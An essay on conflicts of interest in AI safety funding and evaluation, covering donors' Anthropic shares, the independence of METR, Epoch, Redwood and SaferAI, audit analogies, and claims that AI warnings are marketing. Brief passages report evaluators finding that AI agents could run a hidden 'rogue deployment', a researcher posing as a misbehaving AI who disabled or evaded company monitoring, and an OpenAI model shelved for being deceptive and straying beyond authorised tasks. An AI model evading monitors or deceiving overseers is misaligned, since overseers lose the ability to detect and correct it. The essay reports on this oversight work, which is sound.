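An 80% fall would be severe, but Chen thought a fall of about that size was plausible enough to ask grantmakers about. Smaller moves are common. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $87.64 two trading days later, a fall of 21%. The fund with 60% of its money in Anthropic shares would have lost about $1.3 billion.

A binding pause on advanced AI is one thing that could make the shares collapse. A group that campaigns for a pause and depends on grants from this fund is therefore seeking a policy that could nearly halve its funder's budget.

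The group has little reason to hold back for fear that a pause would shrink its grant. Suppose it gets $2 million a year and its work raises the chance of a pause by 0.1 percentage points. If its grant shrank in line with the fund, a pause would cut its funding by $960,000 a year. The expected loss from its own work is only $960 a year, so a grantmaker who dislikes the group is a much bigger threat to its funding.

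The fund has a stronger incentive. The same tenth of a percentage point costs it $4.8 million in expectation, so in a sense the $2 million grant costs $6.8 million. This incentive can affect grantmakers even if they never do the calculation. They may simply find technical research more appealing than a campaign against the company whose shares fund all their other grants.

Donors can reasonably reply that AI shares are a kind of insurance for a safety fund. If AI companies become immensely valuable, the danger is probably greater, and the fund will have more money to address it. The shares would lose value if governments stopped the race to build more powerful AI, but the danger would also fall and the fund would need less money, so a donor who wants a pause might welcome one even if it cost them $4.8 billion.

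The reply works if AI is paused or stops improving, but the shares could also collapse while AI kept advancing. A rival might overtake the company, or a price war might wipe out its profits. The fund would then have little money while the danger was just as great. TNW makes a similar point about evaluators such as Redwood, whose budgets could shrink just as their work became more necessary. Safety groups lost money when FTX collapsed, which had nothing to do with AI slowing down. Even a pause would need people to defend it against companies that wanted it lifted.

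A fund can keep most of the benefit of a donated fortune by selling many of the shares. American charities can generally do this with little or no tax, so a fund that is still 60% invested in one company after the waiting periods end has chosen to be. A donor who wants the insurance that AI shares provide can still keep some, preferably in several companies.

### The charge from inside the movement, and the replies

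On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the online magazine AI Frontiers published an attack on the donors who had done most to build the field. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies to stop them and too willing to let AI systems take charge of the future. Williams wants "humanists" to take the lead instead.

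The second half of this charge concerns beliefs. Some people think that AI systems could have lives worth living and might be worthy successors to humanity. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has argued in the same magazine that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs. Selling all Anthropic shares would not answer that objection, because a person can hold such a view without owning shares.

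The close ties between safety funders and Anthropic are better documented publicly. The former head of the field's largest funder works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Two of the field's main donors invested in the company early, and its employees may supply much of the field's new funding. If those employees do favour technical research over campaigns to shut the industry down, they may be acting in good faith. People who chose to work at Anthropic presumably believe that a careful company can build advanced AI safely, and they will tend to fund work that assumes this.

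Outsiders worry about the same people for a different reason. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) complains that the listing has made a group of effective altruists, open or covert, extremely rich, and fears what the movement will do with the money. Williams is worried about the industry's effect on the movement. Both could be right, but they would want different remedies. For example, Williams would presumably be pleased if Anthropic's staff gave all their money to groups that want to ban superintelligence, but Shultz might not be.

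Before either article appeared, Smith raised the impression that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation", and Berger replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He said he didn't think his organisation had the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He also said companies shouldn't necessarily regulate themselves, and described Anthropic's donors as a collection of individuals whose plans he couldn't predict.

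This accurately describes where Coefficient Giving's money has come from, since most of it is Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune, but it is less reassuring about the future. Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic executives and one of the two main organisations through which people expect the new money to flow. An organisation that hopes to advise thousands of Anthropic shareholders has a reason not to offend them, even before they give it any money. According to Pollard, Berger told an audience in July that he didn't expect his organisation to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role", which would limit the problem if he is right.

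Donors can also answer the charge by getting rid of their shares, as Moskovitz and Tuna did. They would then no longer lose money personally if someone stopped Anthropic, which is the strictest part of the charge. Ties through marriage or friendship would remain, and a charity that keeps the donated shares takes on some of the financial interest. Selling the shares and giving away the cash would avoid passing that interest on, but the donor would miss any later growth, and an Anthropic employee might lose the donation match.

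### Moskovitz's gift to MIRI

Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million in early 2026, which is evidence against the idea that ties to AI companies decide who gets money. He was one of Anthropic's early backers, and MIRI wants an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, which would badly damage Anthropic. His own foundation had stopped supporting MIRI. The gift was more than MIRI spends in a year, so it can't have been a token.

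This is good evidence against the strong form of the charge, that donors with a history in the AI industry will never fund people who want to stop it. Tallinn, another early backer of Anthropic, has also funded MIRI. Astralis, which refuses AI companies' money, lists no protest groups among its grantees. Among these few donors, at least, those with ties to Anthropic have been more willing to fund its opponents.

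The gift is a weaker test of whether shares influence donors, because Moskovitz had already given his away. Even if he had kept them, he would have had little to lose. Suppose MIRI's work with the $10 million raised the chance of a halt by a tenth of a percentage point, and a halt would cut Anthropic's share price by 80%. A $500 million stake would lose $400,000 in expectation, a small fraction of the gift. If the stake had since grown to $5 billion, the expected loss would be $4 million.

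The expected cost would be much larger for an Anthropic co-founder. Each has roughly 240 million shares left, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so the same gift would cost them about $16 million in expectation on top of the $10 million. If they meant to keep their pledge, about $13 million of that $16 million would be money they had promised to charity. They could still decide that preventing extinction was worth it, but their colleagues would know they were paying to put their own company out of its main business.

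The size of the gift matters too. Coefficient Giving's November 2025 grant to Redwood, which studies how to keep AI systems under control while companies go on building them, was more than three times as large. A donor could sincerely support both and still let friendships or old investments affect how much each receives, though one gift isn't enough to tell whether that happened.

A better test will be possible after spring 2027, when many Anthropic employees can give away most of their shares for the first time. Researchers could then compare their gifts with those of donors who care as much about AI but own no AI shares. If both groups gave similar proportions to campaigns for a halt, the charge would look much weaker. But the comparison may be impossible, because donor-advised funds don't have to disclose whose account a grant came from.

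## Evaluators who depend on AI companies or their investors

A campaigner who takes money from Anthropic's early investors can still make arguments that readers can check, but an evaluator's findings require more trust. When METR examines an AI company and reports that the risk of catastrophe is low, few outsiders can repeat the work, because much of the evidence is confidential and the most capable systems may run only inside the company. Unlike campaigners, evaluators also need the company's permission to do their work. They have little to report if a company refuses them access, and those who get access risk losing it.

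Critics often lump together four kinds of dependence that work differently:

| What the evaluator gets | What a harsh verdict might cost it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | The next contract | Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it |
| Free access or computing credit | The chance to test the next model | METR uses AI companies' models without charge |
| Gifts from donors with shares in the company | Part of a future grant | An early investor in Anthropic funds SaferAI, which rates AI companies |
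| Staff who used to work for the company, or might in future | Friendships, or a well-paid job | METR recruits from the same small pool of researchers as the companies |

### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

The best-known case of a payment disclosed too late involves Epoch AI. In November 2024 it published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI systems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch didn't disclose until then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI could also see most of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the arrangement.

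Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said Epoch's agreement with OpenAI had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He said Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems.

The secrecy doesn't show that the score was wrong. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it solved only about 10% of the problems. This didn't prove OpenAI's figure false, because the released version differed from the one in the announcement and Epoch used an updated set of problems. But Epoch's willingness to publish the lower score suggests that OpenAI didn't control what it reported.

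Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists the OpenAI work, and Epoch promises there to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. Epoch has also done paid work for Google DeepMind and xAI, and a small paid pilot for Anthropic. OpenAI commissioned more work in 2026, including an audit of FrontierMath's data. The list gives no amounts for these contracts, so readers can't compare them with the roughly $48 million that Epoch has received from Coefficient Giving since 2022, almost half of it in October 2026.

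Epoch also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that any gains would let it do more in the situations where its work matters most. Donors make the same argument for keeping their AI shares. The argument is harder to accept from an organisation that tests those companies' products, even if the stocks are only part of a diversified portfolio.

### METR and free access

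METR is stricter about funding. It says on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones, or donations those employees direct. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

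METR's ban on employees' gifts is becoming expensive because it rules out any of the $23 billion or so that Anthropic's staff have pledged to charity. That makes the ban a fairly good costly signal, although METR can afford it for now. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026.

METR does accept free use of the companies' models. Companies sell this by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes, and METR describes its free allowance as "significant". Some critics regard the tokens as payment in kind, which seems fair. But permission to use unreleased models is worth more than the free tokens, because METR could probably afford to buy tokens at the public price and couldn't buy access to an unreleased model at any price.

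METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude were informal pilots under confidentiality agreements. At the time, METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and it lacked the access for a proper evaluation. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it told readers not to regard it as having "audited" either model.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They let METR use their most capable internal models and gave it unpublished information about how their own staff used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and played the part of a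 misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or evaded the company's monitoring software with modest effort, though the software would have detected the scheme almost immediately if it had also had access to the researcher's notes.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices in October 2026, with company equipment and access to internal tools. Closer access should make METR's findings more accurate, but it also gives METR more to lose if Anthropic withdraws that access.

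The ties between staff are harder to measure. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, previously worked at OpenAI. She explained in a fundraising post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, that METR has to compete with the leading AI companies for staff. A tester who may want a job at Anthropic in two years has a reason not to offend it. But an evaluator that refused to hire anyone with such prospects would have trouble finding people who understand how companies train AI systems.

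### Redwood, SaferAI and donors with shares

Redwood Research is an example of an evaluator that depends heavily on one donor. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article based partly on tax filings, reports that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Charities often record a multi-year grant in the year they receive it, so the drop may look worse than it was. Even so, the $36 million that Coefficient Giving gave Redwood in November 2025 would cover twelve years of spending at the 2024 rate.

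Eight months later, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked Redwood and METR to investigate. Most of the money from Redwood's largest donor comes from early investors in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Any influence from those investments would have made Redwood harsher on OpenAI, while its wish to be invited back would have made it gentler. There is no public evidence that either affected its findings.

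Two later tests allow a rough comparison. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In October one employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. The evaluators reported new weaknesses both times. Two tests can't rule out favouritism, especially as the systems differed, but an evaluator protecting Anthropic could easily have reported no weaknesses in March.

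SaferAI needs less from the companies because it rates their safety practices from outside. It scores twelve companies on 65 criteria, and Anthropic consistently comes first. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021 and, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, observes the company's board meetings. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its projects, including the rating method. SaferAI has no published policy on disclosing conflicts of interest.

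SaferAI has nevertheless lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to about 1.7 out of 5. This is some evidence against favouritism, though limited. Customers and legislators compare companies with each other, so ranking first probably matters more to Anthropic than half a point. SaferAI publishes its method, so a rater whose donors don't include investors in AI companies could apply the same criteria and check whether Anthropic still came first.

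### The charge that METR cannot judge Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He named METR as an example and compared the arrangement to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Critics attacked the choice within days.

In a post on X, Bass (2026) argued that METR depends on the growth of more than $7 billion in Anthropic stock, which he said Good Ventures owns. According to Bass, Good Ventures funds the network of groups around METR, so METR cannot afford to let Anthropic fail and is in effect "on Anthropic's payroll". He called for a congressional investigation.

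Several links in this chain are weak. Moskovitz and Tuna haven't named the nonprofit that received their shares. METR's public list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, though it isn't complete. The documented connections are older or less direct:

- Open Philanthropy gave about $1.5 million in 2022 to the Alignment Research Center, which METR was then part of.
- Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records $548,000 from Tallinn through SFF in 2025, most of it matching money.
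- Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* records $10 million from Open Philanthropy to the RAND Corporation in September 2025 for Canary, a project on evaluating AI systems that METR has also worked on.

The blogger SE Gyges suspects that the RAND money was meant for METR but admits having no proof, and the grant record lists only RAND. If all $10 million reached METR, it would equal about a seventh of what METR raised in half of 2026. That would be a real financial tie, but a much weaker one than employment.

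*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a stronger case that relies little on who owns shares. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor.

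The last point is the hardest to answer. METR has acknowledged that no law obliges companies to let outsiders test their models, and this would be true even if none of its donors had ties to Anthropic.

Other opponents suspect METR of the opposite fault, exaggerating the danger of AI. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) portrays evaluators as gaining power when the public is frightened. Bass makes both accusations, which are compatible because an evaluator might exaggerate the danger of AI in general while vouching for Anthropic in particular. But if that were true of METR, it should be markedly more favorable to Anthropic than to its competitors, and the two monitoring tests don't show this.

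METR doesn't seem to have replied directly to Bass or Gyges, but its account of its funding contradicts the claim about the payroll. In its conflict-of-interest policy, METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. This only partly answers Gyges, because a friendship remains after it is disclosed.

### What METR went on to write

Five weeks after Bass's post, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing goals that nobody intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from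 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In May METR (2026) had also judged that another part of an Anthropic risk report, on AI systems that automate research, did not adequately support its conclusion. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

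A reader can use Bayes's rule to decide how much the October review should reassure them. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that METR goes easy on Anthropic. If an evaluator that goes easy on the company would publish criticism this sharp 30% of the time, and one that doesn't would publish it 60% of the time, the review should lower their estimate to 33%. These percentages are made up, but they show how one critical review can weaken the charge without refuting it.

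The review shows that METR can criticise Anthropic, but not what METR would have written if it had no friends there and no access to lose. METR criticised the evidence but accepted the conclusion of "low risk", which may well be right and which customers and investors are likely to remember. METR's independence would be tested harder if it found the risk too high just before a profitable release.

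The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their text or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Anthropic deserves some credit for that. But when a company has a veto, the public sees only the reviews it allows, and so learns less from each one.

METR got better terms for its November work, including the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something. It used this right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it withheld information that could speed up other AI developers. That is both a respectable safety reason and a commercial one, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

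### Drug trials and factory audits

There have been too few AI evaluations to measure whether dependence changes the results, but medicine has thousands of studies. Andreas Lundh, Lisa Bero and colleagues (2017) pooled many of them in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence. The review covers 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices with and without company sponsorship.

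| Outcome | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results showed that the product worked | 1.27 times as often | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusion favoured the product | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusion agreed with the results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Part of the gap could have nothing to do with bias, since companies may fund the most promising products. The sponsored studies were no worse on the usual measures of quality and somewhat better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment), so the standard checks didn't detect whatever caused the gap. A company can, for example, run a well-run trial against a weak competitor or leave an unwelcome trial unpublished.

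AI evaluators could have the same problem. In October, METR reasoned from a document that Anthropic wrote. METR's reasoning may have been excellent, but a reader who checks its methods would not discover any evidence that Anthropic left out of the document.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a remedy. Large polluting factories there had to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 factories over two years:

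- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was over the limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules and were more truthful under the new ones, so their honesty evidently depended a good deal on who paid them and whether anyone would check.

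The experiment made all its changes at once, so it can't show how much difference the central pool made by itself. It also involved measurements that a second engineer could repeat, whereas nobody can re-measure the chance that an AI system will cause a catastrophe. But some parts of an AI evaluation can be repeated, as a chimney reading can. For instance, a second team could repeat one in five of the tests of how often a company's monitors catch planted misbehaviour, and publish any large differences.

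### The auditors promised to the White House

In September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported that on 3 December the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the companies will choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

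The announcement lets the companies hire their own auditors, and there seems to be no public plan for anyone else to choose or pay the auditors. Under the old rules in Gujarat, companies also chose and paid their own auditors.

Anthropic, for example, named Accenture as its first "embedded" evaluator, meaning one whose staff work inside the company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund the work directly, though it said in the same announcement that the money should come from a common pool or from government, and that neither source exists yet. There are also no standards for what such evaluators may see or must report.

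Accenture is also a big customer, with the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that an independent evaluator should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not fit this description neatly. It is so large that losing Anthropic's evaluation fees would barely affect it, but its consultants use Claude Code in their work, and a finding that Claude was dangerous would be awkward for them too.

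METR refuses payment, so it can't be an ordinary hired auditor. Anthropic is therefore using both paid and unpaid evaluators, with Accenture on contract and METR working for free. It is also using SecureBio, another outside evaluator. If METR and Accenture, the two main evaluators, examined the same system separately, people could at least see whether Accenture was more lenient.

The companies could copy much of the Gujarat scheme without a new law. If each of the six paid $35 million a year into a pool, the pool would raise $210 million, slightly more than Anthropic's minimum yearly commitment to the Accenture partnership. Random assignment would be harder because few organisations can do this work, METR already has about a sixth of its staff at Anthropic, and companies would have to show their secrets to an evaluator they hadn't picked. And because the accord is voluntary, a company could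 pay its share and still turn away an evaluator it disliked.

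## Accusations that AI warnings are marketing or a paid campaign

Some critics think AI companies benefit when their chief executives tell the public that AI could kill everyone, because the warnings make their products sound powerful and lead to laws that smaller rivals can't afford to obey. Others think rich donors who fear AI have created the public's fear by funding research, journalism, videos and election campaigns. People often make both accusations at once, although the first is about companies that build AI and the second is about people who mostly want to slow it down.

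### Baptists, bootleggers and AI companies

The commercial accusation is older than the AI industry. The story Andreessen borrowed comes from "Bootleggers and Baptists", a 1983 article by Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for US regulators. His example was laws that close liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists argue for these laws in public, which gives politicians a respectable reason to vote for them, while bootleggers stay out of sight and profit from a day without legal competition. Yandle thought regulations tend to last when both groups want them.

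Yandle's theory explains why politicians pass a law, but it doesn't show whether the law does any good. Andreessen stretched the term "bootlegger" to cover anyone paid to worry about AI. Yandle's bootleggers sold alcohol, so a company that sells AI and asks for rules about it is a closer match.

Such a company could gain because many of the costs of obeying a rule are fixed. If every AI developer had to spend $10 million a year on tests and reports, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it, while a startup with $20 million would spend half. Economists call it regulatory capture when a company gets rules shaped to its own advantage like this.

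In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic on X of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting startups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described his fear of what AI might become.

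The law that Anthropic had just supported doesn't fit the charge well. California's SB 53, signed the month before, makes AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million a year in revenue. The startup in the example would be exempt from those duties, as Amodei pointed out in his reply to Sacks. A law meant to crush small rivals would not have included that threshold. Anthropic could still gain an advantage over large competitors that spend less on safety, or expect later laws to cover smaller companies.

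Political donations from others in the industry are mixed evidence for the capture theory. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who invest in many startups, each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that supports light regulation and a single national rulebook to override state laws. This fits the theory. But according to Gage, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, also gave $25 million. If safety rules mainly protected the biggest companies, he would be expected to oppose the network.

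Critics on the left also suspect the companies' motives. *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid* (Ahmed, 2026) accuses AI firms of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation themselves. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who predict doom and people who sell AI both exaggerate what the software can do and distract from the harm it does now. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no such distraction among ordinary readers. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post by the Canadian blogger behind Pixel Envy, describes a fight over whether OpenAI or Anthropic gets to write the rules, apparently with no option to keep both from doing so.

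Sacks and these left-wing critics describe the companies' motives similarly, but he concludes there should be fewer rules, while they mostly want rules the companies haven't shaped. The companies' motives for requesting regulation are therefore a weak argument against it.

### Is alarm good for business?

A company could also profit from alarm without any new law, because if its models can break into computer networks, it can sell both the models and protection against break-ins. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) observed in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* that OpenAI and Anthropic stood to make money from cyber-defence tools just as the Hugging Face breach was making people afraid of rogue AI.

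Anthropic's shares went on sale in November 2026 at about 40% above the last private price, two months after a wave of public fear about extinction. The fear evidently didn't deter many investors, but the price doesn't show that it attracted them, since Anthropic's models were also improving quickly.

In the November 2026 elections, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Days before the vote, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI super PACs were keeping away from closely contested races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog critical of the industry, said this was because the companies had underestimated how much people hate data centres and AI systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". People also object to data centres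 because of electricity bills, so the votes don't measure how much damage the talk of extinction did. But if that talk is advertising, it has gone down badly with people in the towns where the industry needs to build.

Some of the companies' recent decisions look more like costly signals. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that Anthropic had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, though smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days.

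That estimate measures how much the delay helped the world, not how much it cost Anthropic, so it doesn't show that the delay was an empty gesture. Waiting six weeks could lose Anthropic some customers to OpenAI or Google even if it barely postpones the danger. A company that wanted only attention could have published the essay and kept to its training schedule. But some of Anthropic's customers probably choose it because it seems careful, so the delay may have earned back part of its cost. The announcement is moderate evidence that Amodei means what he says and weak evidence that the delay made anyone safer.

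OpenAI's sacrifice is harder to interpret. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. It was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Customers wouldn't want such a model, so OpenAI might have held it back even if nobody there worried about extinction. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

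Anthropic also warns investors about the dangers of AI in its share prospectus, but much of this is a legal precaution. US rules require a company selling shares to the public to describe the important risks of buying them, and buyers can sue if it leaves one out. Lawyers therefore tend to include almost every danger they can think of. A warning in a prospectus is unlikely to be marketing, and it isn't a brave admission either, though a company would be unwise to include claims that its own executives thought were nonsense.

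It is also hard to explain warnings from people leaving AI companies as marketing. Hinton, for example, had no Google product to promote once he had left the company. Commercial interest can explain why some executives are comfortable talking about danger, but the worry began at small nonprofits years before these companies had products to sell.

### From half a billion dollars to $43 billion

In November 2025 Sacks shifted his criticism from Anthropic to the donors. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI. He relied on figures from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has identified hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of AI or a halt to it. She traces much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism: Moskovitz, Tallinn, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, and FTX founder Sam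 Bankman-Fried.

Her totals have grown a great deal, and a conservative advocacy group called the Bull Moose Project has published a far larger one:

| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | Weiss-Blatt, 2023 | Donations to groups concerned with existential risk |
| $883 million | Weiss-Blatt, a second summary | The same field |
| About $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion | Weiss-Blatt's corrections to those two totals | The same, plus $665 million for the Future of Life Institute |
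| $2.879 billion | Weiss-Blatt, October 2026 | Past grants, transfers, recommendations and projections |
| $43 billion | Bull Moose Project | $5.9 billion already given, on all causes, and $37.8 billion promised |

Weiss-Blatt made the corrections in a post on X, which the bookmark collection *Test Information Space* reproduces. Adding the Future of Life Institute more than doubled her lower figure, with no increase in spending. Most of the $665 million came from a single cryptocurrency gift by Buterin in 2021. That money belongs in a list of the field's resources, but money in an endowment hasn't paid for any advocacy yet.

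Her 2026 total combines grants already paid, transfers between funds, recommendations that donors may not follow, and projections of future funding. Adding these together can count the same money more than once. Suppose Moskovitz gives SFF $10 million, SFF recommends all of it for a training programme, and the programme passes $2 million on to a research group. Adding the transfer, the recommendation and the final grant gives $22 million, though Moskovitz gave only $10 million.

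A careful compiler can subtract money that is counted twice, but there are many cases to find. Moskovitz is paying for almost half of SFF's main 2026 round, and Coefficient Giving funds several other grantmakers. The Future of Life Institute also makes grants, so a list could include both its endowment and the gifts it makes from that endowment.

Even so, $2.879 billion is a plausible size for the field. Open Philanthropy's AI funding comes to about $1.85 billion, counting its grants up to 2023, its commitments for 2024 and 2025, and the $1 billion it expects to commit in 2026 under its new name. More than half of that is the 2026 projection. Sacks's supporters are right that the field has a lot of money, but most of it is very recent, so it can't explain opinions that people already held in 2023.

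The Bull Moose Project's number, from *The $43 Billion Machine*, is much less useful. It includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving without limiting them to AI, though Coefficient Giving has spent heavily on malaria and other global health work. The report also counts Reid Hoffman among the funders. He is one of the Democratic Party's biggest donors, but he was an early backer of OpenAI and isn't known for warning that AI will kill everyone.

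In the group's press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, Buzzetti writes that the network has spent $6 billion in support of Democrats and left-wing causes. The report puts political giving at about $611 million, roughly a tenth of that. It also gives 99.8% as the share of donations that went to Democrats from the whole class of donors, while the press release uses the same figure for only Anthropic's founders, board and employees.

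The other $37.8 billion consists of pledges, mainly the Anthropic founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares. Those pledges were worth $112 billion at the listing price, so the same method would now value the "machine" at about $118 billion, without anyone having given more.

According to Pixel Envy, the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, to which President Trump gave $1 million. The New York Post's story about the report, which concerned hidden money, quoted the director of a group called Build American AI without telling readers that the group is connected to Leading the Future.

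### What the donors are buying

An Open Philanthropy spokesperson responded to Sacks by describing the purpose of the money but did not address the amount. The spokesperson told Fortune that AI had enormous potential and unprecedented risks, and that the organisation supported nonpartisan work on managing those risks.

Coefficient Giving's grants are a better answer to the accusation, because a donor who wanted mainly to frighten voters would have divided its money very differently. About $157 million of the $351 million it committed to AI safety in 2025 went to technical research, which rarely reaches the public. Organisers of public campaigns complain that the large funders neglect them.

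Some of the money does pay for persuasion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes safety groups signing up science educators and other video makers, and reports that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 such projects. ControlAI works with creators on videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". One practical reason was that its own YouTube videos had drawn only a little over 8,000 views. Coefficient Giving declined to comment to the newspaper.

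Donors also pay for journalism. The Tarbell Center, which places fellows in newsrooms to report on AI, takes money from funders worried about AI. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* quotes the center's director, Cillian Crosson, as saying that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy, and it acknowledges that some fellows have written about AI's benefits. Crosson's reply addresses interference in particular stories, but a funder who never sees a draft can still affect coverage by paying for more reporters on one subject than another, much as a grantmaker can shape a research field by choosing among sincere applicants.

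If donors had manufactured public distrust of AI, it should have grown roughly in step with their spending. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It then stayed at about half in 2024 and 2025, while Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled. Advocacy may take years to have an effect, so this doesn't rule out some influence. But the largest increase came before most of the money, when millions of people had just tried ChatGPT.

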